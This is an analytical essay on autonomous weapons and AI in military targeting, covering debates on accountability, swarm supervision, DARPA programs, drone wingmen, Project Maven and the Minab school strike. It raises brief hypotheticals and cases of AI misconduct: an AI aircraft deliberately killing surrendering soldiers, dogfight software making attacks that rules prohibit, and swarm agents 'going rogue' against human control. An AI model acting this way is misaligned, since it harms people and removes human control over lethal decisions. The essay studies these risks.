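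Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, warned in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that robots could not distinguish civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) lists three things robots lack: sensors that reveal more than a little beyond a person's presence, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer can use, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield. The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which does not help a programmer. Sharkey's example is the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that dives on radars it does not recognize as friendly. It cannot tell whether a radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

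Part of this has dated, because modern software learns categories from examples and nobody has to write out a definition of a civilian. But someone still has to label the examples, and a person's appearance often doesn't show which label is right. Under guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. To count as direct participation, an act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb or clearing a drain.

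Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that requires understanding a person's intentions. But a soldier also has to infer intentions from what people do, and a machine might learn to do this well. Sharkey himself allowed that an unexpected breakthrough could change his mind. The turret of Ukraine's Droid TW can detect a person but not recognize an enemy, which suggests that his objection still held in 2026 for at least some weapons.

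Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that does the least harm, which software already helps with. For example, a better choice of bomb might kill 50 children at a school instead of 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack near the school at all. Arkin's governor searches for a solution to the easy problem, but for the hard one it looks up a number that a person typed in. A better machine might predict what experienced commanders would decide, but Sharkey thinks an accountable person should make the decision, however accurate the machine is.

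Sharkey overstates his case against the governor when he says that it has no inference engine. The prototype had a program that reasoned from its rules. He is right that it could not identify targets itself. The simulation supplied their identities, and Arkin's team called accurate identification "a major assumption".

He also objects to the names that Arkin gives to parts of his software. One part adds to a number called "guilt" whenever a person reports a violation:

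if *V*<sub>guilt</sub> > *Max*<sub>guilt</sub>, allow no lethal action

Sharkey compares the cutoff to a thermostat, which switches off the heating at a set temperature and feels nothing. The cutoff could still be useful because it would stop a weapon that kept making mistakes. However, it would work only after someone had noticed the earlier ones. Calling it "guilt" could lead a politician to expect much more of it.

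### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, was more interested in blame than in accuracy. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried in the machine's place. His argument runs roughly as follows:

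1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for choices they did not control.
3. Neither the programmers nor the commander control the choices of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody, therefore, can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
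6. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

The first premise is about respect. Sparrow thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the fourth premise, but most of the dispute is about the third.

Armies usually reply that the commander is responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and answers for them. Sparrow agrees that this works for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007, but says it would not work for a machine that really chose its targets, because the commander would decide less as the machine decided more. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers that the commander still chose to switch the weapon on, and could foresee that a weapon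 acting on its own might make mistakes.

This reply closes much of the gap. A commander decides where the weapon goes and for how long, and deserves blame for sending one that cannot recognize surrender to a place where soldiers are likely to give up. Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers supports the reply. He says that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians, since the children are too young to blame and their officers do not control them. But most people would blame an officer who gave a ten-year-old a rifle, precisely because the child could not be expected to know better.

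The reply is weaker when the commander has been careful. Suppose tests found one wrongful attack in 10,000, the area seemed empty, and the weapon bombed surrendering soldiers anyway. The commander can explain to the families why the weapon was there, but not why it killed these men. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents that are nobody's fault, and he objects only to weapons that make such deaths typical. His argument therefore depends on how often a weapon does something a careful commander could not have expected. Better testing would make that rarer, but continued learning after the tests could make it more common.

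Criminal law also has a gap. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, can make commanders liable for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a weapon acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning, and that a machine cannot form criminal intent. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state responsible instead. The families might then be able to claim against the state, but nobody would go on trial. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), states in the United Nations talks on conventional weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, but this does not settle which person should bear it.

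Arkin proposed settling who is responsible before the mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor", a program meant to make clear who is taking responsibility for the robot's use of force. An officer who has accepted that responsibility can hardly complain later of being surprised, but accepting it gives the officer no more control over the weapon.

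Sparrow saw that a person's approval might not solve the problem either. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but that decision depends on the computer's label. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study that tests language models on legal risk in military decisions, raises the same worry about decision-support systems.

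### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often find someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they tend to blame the nearest operator, even if that operator had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who serves as a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation.

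Madeleine Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed "Human Error" in a headline. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it.

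Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the early coverage focused on them and paid much less attention to the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. The law can also focus blame on operators. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that American regulations make airline pilots responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it.

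The soldiers who shot down the Tornado would fit her description if the inquiry had looked only at them and not at the people responsible for the target profile and the training. The Vincennes is a poorer fit, because the Navy disciplined nobody. Armed forces have reasons to protect their own people as well as their equipment, so an operator's nearness to the machine does not determine who is blamed.

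Clearer displays could reduce this problem by giving operators more of the control that others assume they have. But greater reliability could make it worse, because the more reliable a machine becomes, the more its rare failures look like the operator's fault.

### Whether killing requires a human decision

The philosopher Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 with Sharkey, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann. His objection to letting machines make life-and-death decisions would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, because he separates whether a machine could make such decisions well from whether it should make them at all.

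Asaro compares killing in war with a trial. A defendant has the right to argue before a person that a rule does not fit the case, and a program would deny that right even if it always reached the correct verdict. He argues that in war, too, a person must consider the life at stake before taking it. A general can pass that duty to a captain, who then shares it, but not to a machine, because a machine has no duties.

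This is hard to prove to anyone who does not already find it compelling. ICRAC similarly demands that a person be accountable for each such decision. Its paper *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* calls this demand a new principle and does not claim that law, philosophy or science can prove it.

The principle could also lead to more deaths. If machines killed ten civilians in a campaign where soldiers would have killed twenty, insisting on human decisions would mean ten more deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this argument and adds that people already leave some life-and-death decisions to automated air defences. Asaro replies that a machine with better judgment could advise a person instead of replacing one. That is a good answer when the person has time to consider the advice and uses it well, but it does not help much against a missile that is seconds away.

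Another difficulty is that ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a wood does not know who is in it. If the order to fire is enough of a decision about the people there, the order to release an autonomous weapon over the same wood might be enough too. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, later based his case on respect for the enemy and met a similar objection. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, argues that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from weapons that armies already accept.

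Three other philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, argue that nobody can write moral reasoning down as rules and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Software that learns from examples might overcome the first objection, but it would not overcome the second, which concerns why the machine acts rather than how well. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

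Asaro's principle also requires that the person who approves a strike have enough time, training and information to make a real decision, and answer for it. He describes a poorly trained operator who watches a stream of targets on a screen and presses a button to approve each one. He says such an operator may be no better than an automaton. An army could therefore keep a person in the loop for every strike and still break his rule.

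## From 2014: aircraft and swarms that fight alongside people

Giving one person many machines to direct is likely to produce Asaro's operator, who approves one target after another. The Pentagon has worked toward that arrangement since November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for new military advantages over China and Russia. His deputy, Robert Work, promoted it as the Third Offset. In the first offset, in the 1950s, the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army. In the second, from the 1970s, it relied on precision weapons and stealth. Work wanted the third to rely on AI and autonomous machines working with people.

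### The chess model

Work often used chess to explain the idea. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs were skilled at comparing the programs' suggestions and knowing when to look deeper. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the player's strength. Such teams became known as "centaurs", and Work wanted the military to have its own.

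The centaur model no longer holds as a claim about who plays better chess, because the programs kept improving. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled the best programs in a fast game usually chose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top games now end in draws, so any human contribution rarely affects the result.

Human-machine teaming can still be defended for war, which differs from chess in ways that favor people. Unlike a chess program, people in war often have to act without knowing where the enemy is, judge whether someone is trying to surrender, and decide what winning is worth. But this argument supports human judgment only where information is poor or values conflict. It gives little reason to keep a person at the controls in a gun fight between two aircraft, where the goal is narrow and a fraction of a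 second matters.

### One commander and about ninety robots

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET), which held its last trial in 2021, aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, adding ground robots had increased the operator's workload, which often reduced overall performance.

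The OFFSET teams got around this by having the operator direct groups. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the operator marked areas of interest on a tablet. Each drone then moved so that the time the swarm spent in each area came closer to being proportional to the importance the operator had given it.

The commander on Adams's team, which Raytheon BBN led, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander chose a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and software picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The team also wrote plans in advance, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. Adams compared this to a quarterback calling a play, according to engineers.scot (2024).

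The last trial took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* On the main measurement days, one commander controlled 81 to 93 real vehicles and, in the same way, 30 to 125 simulated ones. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and noise. It classed 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the overload was frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time.

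The result is real, but the test conditions made it look stronger. Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for hours every week. The headset had no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task, even though most of the commander's work was visual. For the largest shift, with 140 real vehicles and 60 simulated ones, the two commanders worked together. Other people swapped batteries, watched for accidents and passed on messages. The commander also depended on a radio network that lost contact with vehicles whenever a building blocked the signal. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET team's even higher goal of having one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

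The trial also made it easy to identify targets. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for fighters, civilians and bombs, and each robot looked up the tag's number in a table. OFFSET showed that one person can move a swarm around a town, but it did not test whether that person could check whom the swarm was about to attack.

### Seconds per decision

"Fan-out" is the engineering term for the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that no single figure applies to every case, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

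Suppose each drone needs a decision from its operator once every 300 seconds on average. With *N* drones, the operator has 300/*N* seconds for each decision. Suppose also that a proper look at the picture takes 20 seconds. The operator is then busy for a share *b* = 20*N*/300 of the time. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait before the operator gets to one is

wait = 20*b* / 2(1 − *b*)

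| Drones per person | Seconds available per decision | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 7% | Under 1 second |
| 5 | 60 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 30 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 12 | 25 | 80% | 40 seconds |
| 14 | 21 | 93% | 140 seconds |
| 15 | 20 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 100 | 3 | More than is possible | Keeps growing |

With fourteen drones, the operator has an average of 21 seconds for each 20-second task. Because requests come in bunches, the average one still waits more than two minutes, and by then a truck may have left or a family may have arrived. An operator who wants to catch up has to spend less time on each picture.

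OFFSET's group commands help with movement, because one order to survey a street replaces dozens of orders to individual drones. They help much less with attacks. If 100 drones each report one possible target every five minutes, the operator has three seconds per target. Software could bundle ten targets into one request, so the operator would press a button only every 30 seconds but would still have only three seconds to consider each target.

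Averages also hide the effects of sudden changes in a swarm's size. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked for the color of the one that vanished. When a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, people were less accurate than when the number had stayed the same. After a small reduction, they reported that the task still felt harder than usual for a swarm of that size. Spotting a missing dot is very different from judging a target, but a commander may also perform worst just after a second swarm arrives, when he has the most decisions to approve.

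### Swarms without a central planner

DARPA's next step is *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), which invites researchers to build groups of AI agents that divide up a mission without a person or a central program assigning the tasks. The program will test these software agents only in simulation, with a target of 500 agents in the first phase, 5,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third.

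DARPA suggests an auction as one way to divide up a mission. A person gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach. An agent can pass the mission on, bid for the part it can do and broadcast the rest, or take on the whole thing. If an agent fails, the others bid for its task, so the group does not have to plan everything again. If each of 100,000 agents sent a message to every other, there would be about 10 billion messages. The target is 1 million, or ten per agent, which would still take a person more than 11 days to read at one message a second.

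The solicitation requires the group to remain "under human control", but much of the moment-to-moment control would come from software attached to each agent. For example, researchers could record how a model's internal activity changes when it is assigned a role, then add that difference back to keep it in that role. The group must also survive agents "going rogue", which means developing goals that conflict with the mission. Proposals were due in August 2026, so it is too early for results.

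OFFSET's commander could see a list of active tactics and stop any of them. With 100,000 agents, a person would influence the group mainly through the wording of the mission and the limits set beforehand. If such a group ever directed armed drones and was ordered to stop the rocket attacks on a road, the agents would decide which trucks were launchers, unless the order reserved that decision for a person.

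### AI pilots in dogfights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE), which began in 2019, worked on automating close-range maneuvering, a task that people have almost no time to supervise. Its managers wanted pilots to trust software with this task so that they could concentrate on the wider battle.

In August 2020 eight teams entered programs in a contest of simulated dogfights between F-16s armed only with guns. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries maneuvers in a simulator, gains points for results such as getting the opponent in front of its gun, and loses points for crashing or being hit. Over a huge number of fights it becomes more likely to choose the actions that earned more points, so its tactics come from practice rather than from rules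 written by a pilot.

The contest favored the software. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, which real sensors cannot provide. The software also made head-on gun attacks, which American training rules prohibit because the aircraft could collide.

ACE then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, over Edwards Air Force Base in California, the X-62A maneuvered against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. They fired no weapons. The software had to obey training rules, such as keeping a minimum distance, and safety pilots on board could switch it off. DARPA said that the safety pilots never needed to do so during the dogfights and that the software broke none of the rules.

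The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which suggests that simulator practice was not enough preparation for a real aircraft. The flights are good evidence that an AI agent can maneuver safely near another jet, but because DARPA did not say which side won, they don't show that it fights better than a pilot in real flight.

To measure trust, ACE's researchers put test pilots in the back seat of an L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in front carried out an AI program's control inputs, so it seemed to the test pilot that the AI was flying. The test pilot worked on a battle-management task while sensors recorded their physical reactions and gaze. A pilot who kept glancing outside to check on the aircraft presumably trusted the AI less than one who stayed with the task.

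This is better than asking pilots whether they trust a machine, but it measures only how much they rely on it, not whether they should. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have scored well, even though their system misidentified friendly aircraft. To test whether a pilot's trust is justified, researchers would have to introduce errors and see whether the pilot caught them.

### The Air Force's uncrewed wingmen

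The US Air Force is now buying jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that are meant to work with pilots in this way. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). Aeronautics Magazine reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A followed at the end of October, taking off and landing by itself. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force wants more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade, 500 by 2032 and eventually 1,000.

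In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave a YFQ-44A drone general instructions in flight, and the drone's software worked out the maneuvers and carried out simulated combat tasks. The pilot directed only one drone, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. EDR Magazine's *GA-ASI and USAF demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with F-22 and MQ-20* describes a separate demonstration in which an F-22 ordered an older drone, standing in for the new ones, to change route, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat.

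Both designs have also fired a radar-guided AIM-120 missile, the YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A in November, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports. The targets were digital. The tests showed that the drones can release a missile safely and carry out the steps of an attack, but not whether the software can tell an enemy jet from a friendly one, which Patriot failed to do.

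New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that in the July test, Anduril's software found the target and calculated how to intercept it, a person on the ground gave the order to fire, and the software completed the release. Pentagon policy requires extra review for many autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so the article overstates the policy when it says that standard American protocol forbids autonomous weapon release. For these aircraft, though, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that they "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one.

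The same statement quotes a general as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two claims are compatible if the parameters are narrow. A pilot who orders the drone to fire at one identified aircraft as soon as it is within range has decided on that attack. If the pilot could authorize attacks on any hostile aircraft in a sector for the next ten minutes, the drone would choose the targets, even though a person had given permission. The Air Force has not said publicly how wide the parameters may be.

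Workload will affect how much pilots want the drones to decide without asking them. An earlier Air Force planning figure was two drones for each fighter. If each drone needs a decision every 300 seconds, the pilot has a comfortable average of 150 seconds per decision. But the pilot is also flying a fighter, and in a missile fight both drones may need an answer within the same ten seconds.

Much of the software is still unsettled. In late September, the Air Force was close to choosing a supplier for the software that will fly the missions, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. Both aircraft were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. The Air Force told DefenseScoop it would release only limited details about the exercise.

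### Why Ukraine's drones began to guide themselves

American drone wingmen can wait for a person's order as long as the radio works, but in the war in Ukraine radio links often fail. Both armies there attack vehicles and soldiers with small drones that a pilot steers by watching live video. A jammer near the target drowns out the radio signal more strongly as the drone approaches, and hills and trees block the signal when the drone descends. The pilot tends to lose the video in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

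One remedy is to connect the drone to its pilot by a thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer cannot affect, but the spool adds weight and the fibre can break. The other is for the drone to fly the last stretch by itself. The pilot marks a truck in the video while the link still works. The software stores that part of the image, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep that match in the centre. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Those figures do not come from a controlled trial, but a large gain is plausible because so many drones are lost to jamming.

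In this arrangement a person chooses the target and the machine only follows it, but the person may be unable to change the decision afterwards. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call the drone off when someone steps out of the targeted truck with his hands up. Artillery crews likewise cannot call back a shell once they have fired it.

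A drone that chooses its own target is an autonomous weapon. Its attack depends on how its software classifies objects, which an enemy can try to fool. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek describes stickers that can make software mistake a tank for a school bus. A drone following a target can also make mistakes, such as drifting from a truck to a tractor beside it, but a person has at least looked at the truck first.

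A drone that is following one target can end up selecting another if it loses sight of the first. Suppose the truck drives behind a barn. If the software searches only for that truck and stops when it cannot find it, the pilot has still chosen the target. If it searches for any truck and attacks the first one it detects, the software has selected a new target. The two versions might differ by a few lines of code, and the pilot's screen would look the same in both when he marked the truck.

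How far the jamming reaches also matters. If it covers only the last 500 metres of the flight, the pilot can usually see a target before losing the link. If it covers the last ten kilometres, the pilot may lose the link before there is a target to mark, and an army without a long enough fibre-optic cable has to call off the attack or let the drone find a target by itself.

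## From 2017: Project Maven and faster American targeting

In 2017, the Pentagon's drones were sending back more video than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody ever reviewed the footage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how Robert Work, the official behind the Third Offset, set up a team that year to bring AI into military operations. He put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. The effort became known as Project Maven.

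### From labelled video to a targeting system

Maven began with image recognition. People marked the objects in still pictures, and a program learned from these examples to mark similar objects in new footage. By December 2017 people had labelled 150,000 images, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that a week into combat trials the program could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. That figure does not separate missed objects from wrong labels.

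Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specializes in combining data from many sources, became the main industry partner. Its platform, the Maven Smart System, shows image recognition results on a map with other intelligence and lets users process a target through the later steps toward a strike.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, helped develop the system in a series of exercises. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps relied on the system for targeting, and by early 2026 every major American regional and specialist command had licenses for it. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give the system a permanent place in the budget, which many DARPA projects never get.

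### One target, step by step

Based on CSIS, Probasco and the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the system would process the truck beside the barn, the suspected rocket launcher from the earlier example, roughly as follows.

1. Sensor data: the system takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024. People decide where the drones look and can send them elsewhere.
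2. Detection: software draws a yellow box around the truck. An analyst can reject the label.
3. Fusion: the system shows the truck alongside other records about the farm. An analyst can check how old the records are and whether they agree, and can drop the truck if they don't.
4. Nomination: the truck joins a ranked list of possible targets. Targeting officers can remove it or ask for more pictures.
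5. Pairing with a weapon: an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and launchers by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer chooses one, or none.
6. Legal review: a military lawyer can advise against the attack.
7. Approval: a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, says yes or no. Sensitive targets may go higher.
8. Strike and assessment: a user sends the order through the system and watches the result. Until launch, the commander can still call off the attack.

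A person can stop the process at every step, but the checks are not independent. If the record in step 3 is wrong, the lawyer and the commander will probably read the same wrong record.

A target can also enter the system without any new detection. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites, each with an agency responsible for updating its entry. A building from that database is already labeled, so no analyst is shown a yellow box that they could reject.

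Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems and move detections between them by hand. That was slow and led to copying errors, but it also meant that someone saw the target at every transfer and might notice a mistake. A single system removes those chances, so the formal checks have to catch more of the mistakes.

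### What language models add

Image recognition can find a truck, and a language model lets an analyst ask in ordinary words which trucks have visited a farm at night. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, says that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns, help interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The combined gain would be fiftyfold, but CSIS gives no measurements to support either number.

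The public knows little about what the models have done in operations. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon began replacing in 2026 after a dispute with the company over permitted uses. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. The Washington Post's sources say that Maven suggested and ranked targets in Iran and supplied their coordinates, and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign. They do not say which of those tasks Claude did.

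In practice, a point of interest may differ little from a target, since officers in a hurry will look there first. If a model's summary of the file on the farm leaves out that the best photograph is eight years old, the commander may have no reason to ask about its age.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using the system matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco reports this comparison after interviewing soldiers, officials and contractors and watching one development exercise in June 2023.

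The corps used simulations and live fire against practice targets, while the 2003 team faced a real enemy. The published comparison covers the number of staff and their overall performance, but it does not include either team's rate of wrong identifications or how often people rejected the software's suggestions. It is reasonable evidence that software can replace a great deal of clerical work, but it does not show that the smaller team was as accurate.

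Someone has probably measured at least part of this, because the program hired a company to test its algorithms continuously. Probasco does not give the results. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support the claim.

The exercises offer some encouraging evidence that soldiers can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little training in catching their system's mistakes, whereas these soldiers had used theirs repeatedly and had engineers beside them. It is less clear whether a new user at a busy headquarters would notice the same problem.

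Army leaders hope the system will let units make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, or about 400 a day after the first day. Hostilities were continuing in November, according to Prensa Libre's *La situación en el Pentágono se tensa tras la guerra contra Irán*.

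CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials confirm the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. But the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, and American planners had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. The 86 seconds therefore measure how fast weapons arrived, and are weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each target.

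Officials involved in a Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg anonymously that staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets in past conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's report as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. Reporting on the war describes people vetting and approving targets, and no source describes a strike without approval. This supports his first claim, but only narrowly, because the claim covers only the final decision. The military has not published how long commanders took over each approval or how many of Maven's suggestions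 they refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much those decisions depended on the software.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The bombing had begun elsewhere, and parents were arriving to take their children home. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials put the death toll at 175 or more.

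The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile, as Just Security points out. A preliminary military inquiry also found the United States responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and his government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

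The evidence of outdated data is nearly as good. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that it gained three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. But people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as a military target, and that Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates. Reuters (2026) and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* report much the same from their own sources.

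Why nobody caught the mistake is less certain, because the explanations come from unnamed officials. Those who spoke to Bloomberg described several missed chances:

- One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for targeting.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalizing targets.
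- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the school. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officers bypassed them for "expediency", The New Arab reports in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to Harici's account of the same CNN report, a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

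Officials have disagreed about the role of AI. In March, some told The New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same. In September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

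These accounts can be reconciled. The wrong label came from a database that people had failed to correct, and Maven passed it along. Nobody has produced evidence that an algorithm misidentified the school as a base from an image. But if staff believed that Maven would catch an outdated record, they had less reason to check for themselves. That would be automation bias, even though they were relying only on the absence of a warning.

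CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's, because officers ignored warnings in one while staff waited for warnings in the other. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the target database and other people saw only the finished list in Maven. The Pentagon's full report might settle this. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait at least until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

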